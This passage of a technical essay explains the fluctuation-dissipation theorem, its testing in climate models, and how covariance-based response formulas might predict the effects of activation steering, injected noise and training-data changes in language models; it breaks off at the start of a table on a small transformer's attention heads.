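Climate scientists have spent half a century trying to use the atmosphere's natural fluctuations to predict how it responds to a disturbance. The atmosphere is far from equilibrium because sunlight drives it while friction and radiation drain its energy. Researchers can't repeat controlled experiments on the real atmosphere, but they can test their predictions in a simulation. They run the model undisturbed for thousands of simulated years, use that run to predict the effect of extra heating, and then compare the prediction with a second run that includes the heating.

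The physicist Cecil Leith brought the theorem into climate science in 1975. According to Hassanzadeh and Kuang (2016), in *The linear response function of an idealized atmosphere. Part 2*, he argued that the climate roughly satisfies the theorem's conditions and worked out how to calculate its response to a weak forcing (an external push) from natural variability alone. Part of the appeal, according to Fuchs, in *Climate Response Using the Fluctuation Dissipation Theorem and Limited Sample Size*, is that one could predict the response from observations of the present climate without relying on climate models, which disagree with each other. This is difficult because the observations cover a short period and the calculation involves many variables. Another advantage, according to Branstator, Gritsun and Majda, in *Atmospheric sensitivity to tropical heating as determined from the Fluctuation-Dissipation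 Theorem*, is that the fluctuations of the full system reflect all the important processes, while simply linearising the equations of motion leaves some out.

### The quasi-Gaussian formula

Let $x$ be a list of deviations from the long-run average, such as winds and temperatures at many places and heights. Let $f$ be a constant forcing, such as extra heating in degrees per day. The predicted change in the average is

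$$\langle\delta x\rangle=\left[\int_0^\infty C(\tau)\,C(0)^{-1}\,d\tau\right]f .$$

The factors act from right to left. The inverse covariance $C(0)^{-1}$ corrects for variables that normally vary along with the forced ones, as in the earlier example of two correlated coordinates. The lagged covariance $C(\tau)$ then determines how much of a disturbance remains after a time $\tau$ and which other variables it has reached. The integral is needed because the forcing continues, so today's atmosphere still carries part of the heating from yesterday and earlier days. In practice, researchers compute the integral as a sum over days and cut it off once the correlations have died away.

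For a single variable whose correlations decay exponentially over 10 days, the bracket equals 10 days, so heating of 0.2 degrees per day eventually warms it by 2 degrees. Slower natural fluctuations mean a larger response. Climate models overestimate how long the main pattern of variability outside the tropics persists, by factors of up to two or three and sometimes more. Hassanzadeh and Kuang conclude that, if the theorem holds, the models overestimate the response to forcing by similar factors.

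The formula is called quasi-Gaussian because it uses a Gaussian only for the score and takes its averages from the recording. Falasca and Zanna (2026) point out in *Physics constraints and response validation in discrete-time reduced-order modeling* that it can therefore also predict changes in variance, which a fully linear Gaussian model cannot.

### Heating a simulated atmosphere

*Climate Response Using a Three-Dimensional Operator Based on the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem* (Gritsun and Branstator, 2007) tested the formula on a full atmospheric model. Branstator and Gritsun's slides, *Estimating Atmospheric Response Using Fluctuation-Response Based Methods*, describe the set-up. They used CCM0, a model from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research with nine vertical levels and 18,352 variables, and kept it in a permanent January, which made it stationary. The undisturbed run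 produced 8 million states at 12-hour intervals, or about 11,000 years of weather. They compressed these data into 1,800 patterns that held more than 95 per cent of the variance. They also treated all correlations at lags beyond 30 days as zero, according to *Atmospheric Response Operators from the Fluctuation Dissipation Theorem* (Branstator, Gritsun and Majda).

The forcings were 24 heat sources at the equator and 24 at 40 degrees north. In most cases the predicted response was very similar to the simulated one in structure and amplitude. Gritsun and Branstator also inverted the formula to find the heating that would produce a chosen response, and this worked well too. They then used it to map where heating would most strongly excite the main pattern of northern winds. New simulations confirmed most of those locations, including the Arctic and the tropical Indian Ocean. They attributed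 the formula's failures at least partly to the compression into patterns.

In 2008 Gritsun, Branstator and Andrew Majda extended the predictions to rainfall, the variance of the winds and the transport of heat. The predicted patterns were again very similar to the simulated ones, but the predicted amplitudes were about 20 per cent too large. This extension matters for steering because the quantity of interest there is usually a function of the activations, such as the probability of a refusal.

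Other groups had less success. Ring and Plumb (2008) found that a simpler model of the atmosphere agreed with the theory qualitatively but not in several quantitative respects. *The Physics of Climate Variability and Climate Change* (2019), a review, describes the agreement in several such studies as good but qualitative, and objects that the Gaussian approximation amounts to treating the climate as a system in equilibrium. This objection goes too far, because the formula is also exact for some systems far from equilibrium, such as the linear brain models described earlier. But the real atmosphere is neither linear nor Gaussian, so we should expect some error.

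Fuchs and Sherwood (2016) adapted the method to a model with a seasonal cycle, which makes the climate non-stationary. They found that the method's skill was, if anything, slightly better than without the cycle.

### Patterns with little variance

The inverse covariance matrix causes the main practical problem. Any covariance matrix can be split into uncorrelated patterns $e_k$, which climate scientists call empirical orthogonal functions, each with its own variance $\lambda_k$. Then

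$$C(0)^{-1}=\sum_k\frac{1}{\lambda_k}\,e_k e_k^{\top}.$$

A pattern that hardly varies has a tiny $\lambda_k$, so it contributes a huge term, and any error in estimating it also becomes huge. The usual remedy is to keep only the patterns with the most variance. This stabilizes the inverse, but the formula then ignores any forcing outside those patterns.

Hassanzadeh and Kuang tested the quasi-Gaussian formula on a simplified, dry model atmosphere whose true response they already knew from applying hundreds of weak local forcings one at a time. Using about a million days of undisturbed data, the formula made errors of between 6 and 44 per cent in amplitude. For each test, they chose the cut-off time and number of patterns that best matched the known response, so a forecast made without knowing the response would probably do worse. A fifth of the data gave results almost as good, which suggests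 that more data would not have helped much.

To isolate the effect of dropping patterns, they put the measured response into a linear equation with 200 variables and Gaussian noise, for which the formula is exact given enough data. After 15 million simulated days, the formula was off by 11 per cent for temperature and 8 per cent for wind. Keeping only the 81 leading patterns, which held 90 per cent of the variance, raised the errors to 31 and 62 per cent. The errors were still 25 and 64 per cent within those 81 patterns, so the missing part of the response was not the main cause.

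One of their two-variable systems makes the reason clear:

$$\dot z_1=-z_1+5z_2+f_1+\text{noise},\qquad \dot z_2=-2z_2+f_2+\text{noise}.$$

If the noise is equally strong in both equations, the leading pattern lies close to $z_1$ and accounts for 94 per cent of the variance. A unit forcing along this pattern moves its average by 1.4. A unit forcing along the other pattern, which accounts for 6 per cent of the variance, moves the leading pattern's average by 2.3, because $z_2$ feeds strongly into $z_1$. An analyst who kept only the leading pattern would predict no change from this second forcing. A direction with little natural variance can therefore still have a large effect on other directions.

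### Learning the score from data

The other weak point is the Gaussian assumption itself. In Hassanzadeh and Kuang's atmosphere, the skewness of daily temperature reached 2 in places, whereas a Gaussian has a skewness of 0. Giorgini, Deck and colleagues (2024), in *Response Theory via Generative Score Modeling*, dropped the assumption by training a neural network to estimate the score with respect to the state. They borrowed the technique from image generators. One adds a small amount of noise $\sigma z$ to each recorded state, where $z$ is standard Gaussian noise, and trains the network to guess $z$ from the noisy state $x'$. If noise has pushed a state out of a crowded region, the best guess of $z$ points away from that region, so its negative points back towards higher density. Precisely,

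$$\nabla\log\rho_\sigma(x')=-\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}[z\mid x'],$$

where $\rho_\sigma$ is the density slightly blurred by the noise. The learned score then replaces the Gaussian one in the generalised relation.

They tried this on three systems, each with 1,024 variables on a 32 by 32 grid. For a linear system with Gaussian statistics, the learned score and the Gaussian formula did equally well. The second system described a mixture separating into two phases, and its values clustered around two peaks. The Gaussian formula overestimated the response of neighbouring points in this system, while the learned score agreed with direct simulation. The third system was a turbulent fluid that was close to Gaussian at this resolution, and the learned score improved on the Gaussian formula by less.

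The Gaussian formula may be good enough for many purposes. In *Predicting Forced Responses of Probability Distributions via the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem*, Giorgini, Falasca and Souza (2025) tested the formula and a learned score on climate models with one, three and six variables. In the one- and six-variable models, the formula predicted changes in the mean well, but its predictions for the variance, skewness and kurtosis were biased. In the three-variable model, its predictions for the mean were visibly inaccurate too. The learned score matched the reference response in all three models.

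Giorgini, Bischoff and Souza (2025), in *Statistical Parameter Calibration via the Generalized Fluctuation Dissipation Theorem and Generative Modeling*, give numbers for a one-variable climate model,

$$\dot x=F_0+ax+bx^2-cx^3+\text{noise}.$$

They compared each prediction with the result of changing a parameter slightly and simulating again.

| Quantity and parameter changed | Direct simulation | Learned score | Gaussian formula |
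| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean of $x$, per unit of constant forcing $F_0$ | 1.50 | 1.58 | 2.13 |
| Mean of $x^2$, per unit of $F_0$ | 2.72 | 2.93 | 2.09 |
| Probability that $x\le 2.5$, per unit of $F_0$ | −0.090 | −0.108 | −0.079 |
| Mean of $x$, per unit of $a$ | 1.36 | 1.38 | −0.76 |

Changing $F_0$ is the closest analogue of adding the same steering vector at every step. The Gaussian formula overestimated the effect of this change on the mean by 42 per cent, even though it had done well on the mean in a very similar model, possibly because the earlier test used a brief push, whereas predicting the response to a constant push adds up the errors at every lag. The formula gave the wrong sign for the response to a change in $a$, which, like an ablation, is a push that depends on the state.

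For the probability in the third row, however, the Gaussian formula came closer to the simulation than the learned score did. The exact score, which is known for this model, gave −0.107, almost the same value as the learned score, so the network did not cause the discrepancy.

In *A Response Theory Probe for Learned Stochastic AI Simulators, Tested on Lorenz-63*, Böger, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) approximate the score by a weighted sum of chosen functions of the state, which is more flexible than a Gaussian and simpler than a neural network. Integration by parts lets them compute the best weights from averages over the recording, without estimating the density. If the chosen functions are just the coordinates, the result is the quasi-Gaussian formula, and adding products of coordinates gives the first correction to it.

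### Near a tipping point

A better score cannot help where the response itself stops being proportional to the push. Böger and colleagues write the response to a brief push as a sum of modes that decay as $e^{\lambda_k t}$, with weights $\beta_k$ that depend on the push and on the quantity measured. Adding up the response over all times gives the susceptibility to a constant push:

$$\chi=-\sum_k\frac{\beta_k}{\lambda_k}.$$

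Every $\lambda_k$ has a negative real part. As a system approaches a tipping point, the slowest mode takes longer to decay, its $\lambda_k$ approaches zero, and $\chi$ grows without bound unless the push leaves that mode unexcited. Lucarini, Pavliotis and Zagli (2020) explain in *Response Theory and Phase Transitions for the Thermodynamic Limit* that the linear approximation also works for a shrinking range of pushes. A ball in a bowl shows both effects. As the bowl flattens, the same force moves the ball further, until it is enough to push the ball over the rim.

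The undisturbed recording usually contains a warning, because the variance and the correlation time also rise as the slowest mode slows down. Lucarini and colleagues describe an exception in very large groups of identical units that pull on each other. Suppose a unit shifts by $\chi f$ under a push $f$ when the group average stays fixed. If the average moves by $\delta m$, it pulls on each unit with an extra force $\theta\,\delta m$, where $\theta$ is the strength of the coupling. Then $\delta m=\chi(f+\theta\,\delta m)$, and so

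$$\delta m=\frac{\chi}{1-\theta\chi}\,f .$$

This grows without bound as $\theta\chi$ approaches 1, although $\chi$ itself stays finite. A suitably chosen correlation time also stays finite, so someone who watched only that statistic would miss the transition.

A single forward pass of a language model has a fixed number of layers, so it contains no mode that could take ever longer to decay. Such a mode could exist when the model generates thousands of tokens, because its output is fed back as input.

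### Copying the method for activations

These climate papers cover physical models and neural networks trained to imitate them. None applies the method to a language model's activations, though most of the steps would carry over.

If the experimenter adds the steering vector at one layer and position, the sum over lags disappears, leaving the regression described earlier, which uses all the activation's coordinates. If the experimenter adds the vector at every token, the full climate formula is the better model, with token positions in place of days, provided the activation statistics stay the same throughout the text.

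Language models have one big advantage over the atmosphere, in that separate prompts can serve as independent samples, whereas successive days of weather resemble each other. For roughly Gaussian activations with $d$ coordinates, standard regression theory puts the variance of the predicted effect of a unit push along $v$ at about

$$\frac{s^2\;v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v}{n-d},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, $n$ is the number of prompts and $s^2$ is the variance in the output that the regression leaves unexplained. For a residual stream with 4,000 coordinates, tens of thousands of prompts would be a reasonable start. If $v$ is one of the uncorrelated patterns and has a hundredth of the typical variance, the same precision takes about a hundred times as much data.

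The harder problem is that later computation depends on activations at many positions. A hundred positions with 4,000 coordinates each give a covariance matrix with 160 billion entries, so keeping only the leading patterns seems unavoidable, and this introduces the error that Hassanzadeh and Kuang measured. Keeping the steering direction as an extra pattern would not fully solve this, because any dropped pattern correlated with the steering direction would bias the estimate, just as regressing on $h_2$ alone did in the two-coordinate example.

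The amount of data a learned score would need is harder to estimate. Learning the score for the one-variable climate model took about 100,000 effectively independent samples. The 1,024-variable systems were manageable partly because the same physics applies at every grid point, which a convolutional network can exploit. An activation's coordinates have no such arrangement. Falasca and Zanna recommend the Gaussian formula when data are scarce and a learned score when they are plentiful. Agreement between the two methods would not prove that activations are nearly Gaussian, because Giorgini, Deck and colleagues found that their network tended to reproduce the Gaussian result when it had too little data or training.

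A learned score also needs checking. Giorgini, Falasca and Souza generate new states from it and compare each variable's histogram with the recording. This test can miss serious errors because individual histograms don't show how variables are correlated. Böger and colleagues found that checks can also miss errors in neural networks trained to imitate a chaotic system. A quarter of the runs of one type of network passed every check on ordinary statistics and had the right susceptibility to a constant push, but misrepresented the slow modes that shape the response over time. With a language model, an experimenter can test the predictions directly by applying some of the pushes.

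## Sampled text and injected noise: where the relation is exact

We can write down the probability distribution of the tokens a language model samples after a fixed prompt, and of the noise an experimenter adds to its activations, but not of the atmosphere or of activations that vary from prompt to prompt. In the first two cases, an exact identity gives the slope of the system's response to steering from a correlation in the unsteered system.

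### The next token

For each token $i$ in its vocabulary, the model computes a number $z_i$, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

This is the Boltzmann distribution with $-z_i$ as the energy and the temperature set to one. Raising one token's logit is like switching on a field that favours that token, so the static form of the theorem applies. Let $1_i$ equal 1 if the model samples token $i$ and 0 otherwise. Then

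$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_j}=\mathrm{Cov}(1_i,1_j)=\begin{cases}p_i(1-p_i)& i=j\\ -p_i\,p_j & i\neq j.\end{cases}$$

The slope is exact, but a linear prediction from it is accurate only for small pushes. A token with probability 0.2 has a slope of $0.2\times0.8=0.16$, so the linear prediction after adding 1 to its logit is 0.36, while the actual probability is 0.40.

| Starting probability | Push to the logit | Linear prediction | True probability |
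| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.0020 | 0.0027 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1.75 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.001 | 5 | 0.006 | 0.13 |

Linear prediction has its largest proportional errors on rare behaviours. For a common token and a large push, the linear formula can give a probability above 1, which is obviously wrong. For the rare token here, it gives 0.006, which looks reasonable but is about 22 times too small. Each unit of push multiplies this token's probability by roughly 2.7 while the token remains rare, but the linear formula adds the same 0.001 every time. A push of 6.9 brings the token to a probability of one half, whereas the linear formula predicts that this takes a push of 500.

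Part of the trouble comes from the choice of quantity. Adding any amount to a single token's logit, however large, raises that token's log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by exactly that amount. But a steering vector changes all the logits, so this exact relation doesn't apply.

At the last layer, the logit of token $y$ is the dot product of the final activation $\lambda$ with a fixed vector $\gamma_y$, the token's unembedding vector. (Some models also normalise the activation first.) Adding a vector $d$ to $\lambda$ multiplies each token's probability by $e^{d\cdot\gamma_y}$, up to rescaling. That is a tilt, so although $d$ displaces the activation, it acts as a force on the distribution over tokens, and the formula contains a plain covariance with no inverse. As Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, use in their method, a small $d$ moves the average unembedding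 vector by

$$\mathrm{Cov}[\gamma\mid\lambda]\,d,$$

where the covariance is over the next token before the push.

This covariance varies by token position, so the same vector can have a large effect at one position and almost none at another. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a last-layer steering vector to improve the mathematical reasoning of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They added it at every position, but its main effect was to make "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. Appending "To" to the prompt without the vector gave about three quarters of the vector's gain in accuracy. The vector probably had little effect at other positions because the slope $p(1-p)$ is close to zero wherever "To" would be an implausible next word.

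Park and colleagues also used the relation in reverse, to find the push that produces a chosen change in the average. This requires inverting the covariance, which fails when the model is nearly certain of its next word. If the only likely words are "father" and "uncle", the covariance contains no variation between male and female words, so it cannot be used to find the push from "father" to "mother". They added a small multiple of the identity matrix to make the inverse exist, and recomputed the covariance after every small step. In Gemma-3-4B, this moved probability between paired words such as "maintain" and "maintains", and shifted less to unrelated words than ordinary steering did.

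For a push at an earlier layer, we also need the Jacobian $J$, the matrix that says how a small change there alters the final activation. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, predicted how far a push $d$ would move the next-token distribution, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

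$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,d^{\top}J^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)\,J\,d.$$

The prediction had no fitted parameters. Across 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, covering 11 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, the ratio of measured to predicted change had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. For 303 ablations of sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-410M, the predicted and measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.997.

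Picozzi's formula does far better than the single-feature regressions of Guo, Li and Chen because it uses different information, namely the covariance over possible next tokens after one prompt, where the probabilities are exact, and the Jacobian, which gives the effect of the layers in between. Because the Jacobian is a derivative of the model, the result does not show that correlations among activations would have been enough. The formula is also less accurate for larger pushes. Picozzi predicted how many times more an ordinary steering direction disturbs the output than the least disruptive direction with the same intended effect. At three increasing push sizes, the measured ratio averaged 92, 86 and 76 per cent of the predicted ratio.

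### Whole continuations

People usually care about a whole answer, such as whether it contains a refusal. Fix a prompt, and let $p_s(y)$ be the probability that the model writes the continuation $y$ when an experimenter adds $s$ times a steering vector to its activations. Let $f(y)$ be any number that depends only on the text, for instance 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The average of $f$ changes with $s$ only because the probabilities change:

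$$\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathbb{E}_s[f]=\sum_y f(y)\,\frac{dp_s(y)}{ds}=\sum_y p_s(y)\,f(y)\,\frac{d\log p_s(y)}{ds}.$$

At $s=0$ the right-hand side is an average over unsteered text. Write $S(y)$ for the derivative of $\log p_s(y)$ at $s=0$, which is the score with respect to the steering strength. Its average is zero, because the probabilities add up to one at every $s$. The average of the product is therefore a covariance:

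$$\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathbb{E}_s[f]\Big|_{s=0}=\mathrm{Cov}_0(f,S),\qquad S(y)=\sum_t\frac{\partial}{\partial s}\log p_s(y_t\mid y_{<t})\Big|_{s=0}.$$

For a single token and a push to one logit, $S=1_j-p_j$ and the softmax identity comes back.

The derivation doesn't assume equilibrium or stationarity, and the activations can have any distribution, but the text must be random. Under greedy decoding, the unsteered model always writes the same continuation, so the covariance is zero. Steering doesn't change the text until it makes a different token the most probable one, and the covariance can't be used to predict the steering strength at which that happens.

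Williams (1992) proved this identity in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, for networks with random units that learn from a reward. When the reward, minus any suitable baseline, is multiplied by the derivative of the log probability of a unit's output with respect to a weight, the product equals on average the slope of the expected reward with respect to that weight. In a version for tasks with many time steps, the derivatives add up over the steps, as they do over tokens in $S$. The steering strength can take the place of the weights. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) lists the method's names, including REINFORCE, the score function estimator and the likelihood ratio method.

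Physicists use it too. In *Malliavin weight sampling*, Warren and Allen (2013) calculate how a simulated system would respond to a push, using only runs without one. At each step they add the derivative of the log transition probability to a running total, then correlate that total with the quantity of interest. They point out that the method does not assume detailed balance and works for systems that have not reached a steady state. For a particle in a bowl-shaped potential, 100,000 simulated trajectories gave responses close to the exact ones. Replacing the transition probability with the next-token probability turns their running total into $S$.

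### Computing the score, and its noise

Computing $S$ requires the model's weights and a derivative through the network, so recorded activations alone are not enough. Each token's contribution measures how much more the push favours the chosen token than the average alternative, which depends on every later layer and on the pushes at earlier positions.

One set of samples can serve every steering vector at a layer if we record gradients for those samples. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing a network's derivatives, gives the gradient $g(y)$ of the log probability of $y$ with respect to a vector added at that layer. For any steering vector $v$, the score is $v\cdot g(y)$, so the predicted slope is $v\cdot\mathrm{Cov}_0(f,g)$. This is close to the relation in the fluctuation-dissipation theorem, but with gradients in place of activations. If the outcome is a smooth function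 of the activations, backpropagation gives its slope directly and with less computation.

Sinii and colleagues trained their vectors with this kind of gradient, using 128 prompts and 16 continuations per prompt at each step. Because the vectors start at zero, the first gradient comes from unsteered text and is mathematically a fluctuation-response calculation, though the paper presents it as ordinary reinforcement learning. The accuracy results come after many updates, so they show that the correlation is useful for training but do not test how well it predicts the effect of one small steering vector.

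Noise is the main practical obstacle, and it grows with the length of the text. Suppose every token is "yes" or "no" with equal probability, the push raises the logit of "yes" at every position, and $f$ records whether the first token is "yes". The true slope is 0.25. If we subtract the average from $f$ and use only the first token's score, every sample gives exactly 0.25. If we instead sum the score over a continuation of 400 tokens, the other 399 add only noise, with a standard deviation of about 5 per sample. Estimating the slope to within 10 per cent then takes about 40,000 samples.

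He, Luo and colleagues (*VL Norm*, 2025) found the same growth in a real model. They sampled 128 answers to a mathematics problem from Qwen2.5-7B and computed the training gradient from each. The squared distance from the average gradient rose in proportion to the length of the answer. They explain this by treating the tokens' contributions as independent and equally noisy. The tokens' contributions to $S$ are exactly uncorrelated, because each averages to zero given the preceding text, so the variance of $S$ is the sum of their variances.

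Some of the noise is avoidable. Leaving out tokens that come after the outcome is settled introduces no error, as in the example. When a system is in a steady state, Warren and Allen also count only the part of the running total from a recent window. The window has to be longer than the system's memory, and a language model's output may depend on something thousands of tokens earlier. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) reports a method that reduced the variance of gradient estimates in all 135 comparisons on a GPT-2 model trained to control sentiment. The remaining variance was between 11 and 98 per cent of the original, so the gain was negligible for some quantities.

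The covariance is also hard to estimate for rare behaviours. If one continuation in a thousand contains the behaviour, 10,000 samples contain about ten examples, and the estimate depends on those ten. If the samples contain none, the estimate is zero, whatever effect the steering vector would have.

For a large push there is an exact formula that avoids the linear approximation:

$$\mathbb{E}_s[f]=\mathbb{E}_0\!\left[f(y)\,\frac{p_s(y)}{p_0(y)}\right].$$

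It reweights unsteered text by how likely the steered model would be to write it. Computing the weights requires running the steered model on that text, so this is no longer a prediction from the unsteered model alone. It also quickly becomes impractical. In the yes-or-no example, with 100 tokens and a push of 1, the average squared weight is about 250 million. By the usual rule of thumb, matching one steered sample would take about that many unsteered ones.

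### Adding noise to an activation

An experimenter can also create the fluctuations. Add Gaussian noise $\xi$, with variance $\sigma^2$ in every coordinate, to an activation $h$, and let $F$ be the outcome. The score of the noise is $-\xi/\sigma^2$, so Stein's lemma gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(F(h+\xi),\,\xi\big)}{\sigma^2}=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla F(h+\xi)\big].$$

This time the Gaussian assumption holds by construction. The right-hand side is the gradient of $F$ averaged over the noise, which can differ from the gradient of $F$ itself. For $F(h)=h^3$ at $h=0$, the true slope is 0 and the smoothed slope is $3\sigma^2$. Reducing the noise reduces this difference, but if the outcome also depends on sampled text, the effect of very small noise is hard to detect against the variation between samples.

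The number of runs needed to estimate the gradient grows with the number of coordinates. For a nearly linear $F$ with $n$ coordinates and $N$ noisy runs, the squared error of the estimate, relative to the gradient's squared length, is about $n/N$. With 4,000 coordinates, reducing the error to 10 per cent of the gradient's length takes about 400,000 runs.

Ikemoto (2026), in *Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations in Noise-modulated Neural Networks*, used correlations with noise to train small networks. Each unit compares its input with two random numbers and outputs 1 if the input exceeds exactly one of them. Without noise the units never output 1, so the network runs 64 times on each input and the results are averaged. Ikemoto wanted to recover the gradients from these runs without backpropagation's step of sending errors back through the network's own weights.

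The simplest rule regresses the loss, a measure of the network's error, on the firing of one unit at a time and multiplies the resulting coefficient by the slope of the unit's response to its input. Ikemoto identifies a linearisation error in this rule that more samples do not remove. The regression summarises all of a unit's downstream effects in one linear coefficient and leaves out interactions between units that fluctuate together.

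A second rule works layer by layer. The input to each unit is an exactly linear function of the previous layer's outputs, so regressing the input on those outputs recovers the connecting weights. Multiplying the estimated weights and slopes, from the output backwards, rebuilds the gradient. Ikemoto compared the rules on a network with two hidden layers of 64 units that learned $\sin x$.

| Source of the gradient | Final mean squared error |
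| --- | --- |
| Backpropagation | 0.00057 |
| Layer-by-layer covariances | 0.00056 |
| Covariance of loss and unit, times local slope | 0.035 |
| Covariance of loss and unit alone | 0.096 |
| Extra noise added to every unit | 0.027 |

Partway through training in a smaller version of the network, the layer-by-layer updates still closely matched the direction of the true gradient, with cosine similarities of 0.89 to 0.99. For the simpler rule with the local slope, the similarity fell to 0.19 in the hidden layers. The method in the last row of the table is closest to the identity above. Apart from the smoothing, its extra noise avoids the simple rule's linearisation error, so the method's poor result probably reflects sampling error.

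The covariances in the table come from repeated runs on the same input. When Ikemoto pooled the runs across inputs, the simpler rule's error rose from 0.035 to 0.42 and learning practically failed. Pooling mixes the effect of a unit's firing with differences between inputs, and correlating activations across prompts to predict steering carries the same risk.

In another check, the units in a layer shared 90 per cent of their noise variance, which recreated the example of two correlated coordinates in a working network. The layer-by-layer rule, which regresses on one unit at a time, ended with an error of 0.023, compared with 0.0013 for backpropagation. Using the inverse covariance matrix of the whole layer reduced the rule's error to 0.0018.

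Ikemoto also tried to estimate the error at the output by regressing the loss on the output's own fluctuations. These were skewed, which biased the estimate by the amount theory predicts, and the final error rose to 0.024. When Ikemoto instead added symmetric noise to the output and correlated the loss with that noise, the final error fell to 0.0009. This worked better because the score of Gaussian noise is proportional to the noise itself, while the output's own fluctuations were a poor substitute for their score.

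In recognising handwritten digits, the layer-by-layer rule came within 0.6 percentage points of backpropagation's accuracy with two or three hidden layers. With four, the gap was 1.9 points, because noise from earlier layers made the units in later layers fluctuate together. Arranging the noise so that these shared fluctuations could be subtracted reduced the gap to about one point. A language model has dozens of layers. Its attention components also multiply activations by one another, so a regression between neighbouring layers would not recover a fixed set of weights, whereas in Ikemoto's networks it does.

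## Model weights: predicting the effect of a change in training data

Researchers in one language-model interpretability programme add noise to a network's weights instead of its activations, and they cite the fluctuation-dissipation theorem. They let a trained network's weights fluctuate slightly, record how its behaviour varies, and use the correlations to predict how the network would change if they altered its training data. The method does not predict what happens when someone adds a vector to the activations.

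Yaida (2018) had earlier linked the theorem to training by deriving fluctuation-dissipation relations for stochastic gradient descent. This standard training algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps, using a random batch of examples for each step. The relations hold once the statistics of the weights have stopped changing, so they help to decide when to reduce the step size.

### A probability distribution over networks

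Training produces one set of weights. Bayesian statistics instead gives every possible set of weights a probability that depends on how well it fits the data. Let $w$ be the full list of weights and $L(w)$ the loss, which for a language model is the average of minus the log probability it gives to the correct next token. The posterior distribution is

$$p(w)\propto \pi(w)\,e^{-n\beta L(w)},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $\pi(w)$ is the prior, the distribution assumed before seeing any data. Setting $\beta=1$ gives the ordinary posterior, and a smaller $\beta$ spreads the probability over more networks. Apart from the prior, this is a Boltzmann distribution with the loss as the energy and $1/n\beta$ as the temperature.

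Now replace a small fraction $h$ of the training data with text from another source, such as computer code. If $L'(w)$ is the loss on the new source and $\Delta L=L'-L$, the total loss becomes $L+h\,\Delta L$. The posterior gains a factor $e^{-n\beta h\Delta L}$, which is a tilt, so the static form of the theorem gives the change in the average of any quantity $B(w)$:

$$\frac{d}{dh}\langle B\rangle\Big|_{h=0}=-\,n\beta\;\mathrm{Cov}(B,\Delta L).$$

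Networks that do better on code gain probability, so if those networks also tend to have a high $B$, the average of $B$ rises. *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) proves this as the fluctuation-dissipation theorem and calls $-\mathrm{Cov}(B,\Delta L)$ the susceptibility. Elliott and Murfet note that Bayesian statisticians independently found the same identity as a measure of how sensitive a posterior is to individual data points.

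For example, suppose a model has a single weight, $w$, which is the number it predicts, and its loss is half the squared error. If the training data average 10 and the prior is flat, the posterior is a Gaussian centred on 10 with variance $1/n\beta$. For a new source that averages 20, $\Delta L$ equals $-10w$ plus a constant, so the covariance of $w$ with $\Delta L$ is $-10/n\beta$ and the predicted slope is 10. Replacing a tenth of the data should therefore move the average of $w$ from 10 to 11, the average of the new mixture.

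The relation holds by construction, because the researchers choose a distribution of Boltzmann form and the data enter it only through the loss. The loss is an average over examples, so any change in the data mixture is a tilt of that distribution. Unlike climate scientists, the researchers don't have to estimate an unknown density, and the network can be arbitrarily nonlinear.

Steering would need a different formula. Adding the same vector to a layer's output at every position is equivalent to changing a bias, a constant that the layer adds to its output. This shifts the weights instead of reweighting the distribution over them, so the relevant correlation would be with the score, the gradient of the log posterior density with respect to the bias. Measuring that correlation would amount to injecting noise into the activations, as in the previous section, while also randomly perturbing all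 the other weights.

### Sampling with noisy gradient steps

Nobody can list all the networks that fit a large dataset, so the researchers sample only networks close to the trained weights $w^*$. They use a Gaussian prior centred on $w^*$ and an algorithm called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step is

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big[n\beta\,\nabla L_m(w_t)+\gamma\,(w_t-w^*)\Big]+\sqrt{\epsilon}\;\eta_t .$$

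The first term in the brackets moves the weights in the direction that reduces $L_m$, the loss on a small random batch. The second pulls them back towards $w^*$ with strength $\gamma$. The last term, $\eta_t$, is Gaussian noise drawn anew at each step, and $\epsilon$ sets the step size. With small enough steps and enough time, the fraction of time the weights spend in each region is about equal to that region's posterior probability.

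The researchers periodically save a draw and compute $B$ and the loss on each token of interest. The covariance between $B$ and a token's loss across draws gives that token's susceptibility, and the response to any new source is the average susceptibility of its tokens. The same set of draws can therefore be used to predict the effect of any change in the data. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) gives typical settings for a small model: four independent chains, 100 draws, batches of 16 and $n\beta=30$.

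### Finding the parts of a small transformer

Elliott and Murfet use a simulated magnet to illustrate how such covariances can reveal a system's structure without anyone inspecting it. The magnet is a 20 by 20 grid of spins that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. Elliott and Murfet divided the grid into three regions, with a wall between the second and third, and used 20,000 samples to compute the covariance of a few single spins with the total of each region. The covariances were about 25 to 41 for a spin's own region and no more than about 1 across the wall.

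In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the regions with attention heads, the parallel units in each layer's attention, and the single spins with tokens of text. Their transformer had 3 million parameters and two layers of eight heads each. For each head, $B$ was the rise in the overall loss when only that head's weights varied. The data shifts were towards particular kinds of text, such as GitHub code or legal documents. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each dataset, then split the table of responses into uncorrelated patterns, much as climate scientists do with weather data.

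| Pattern | Share of variance in the first layer | Share in the second layer | Text involved | Heads involved |
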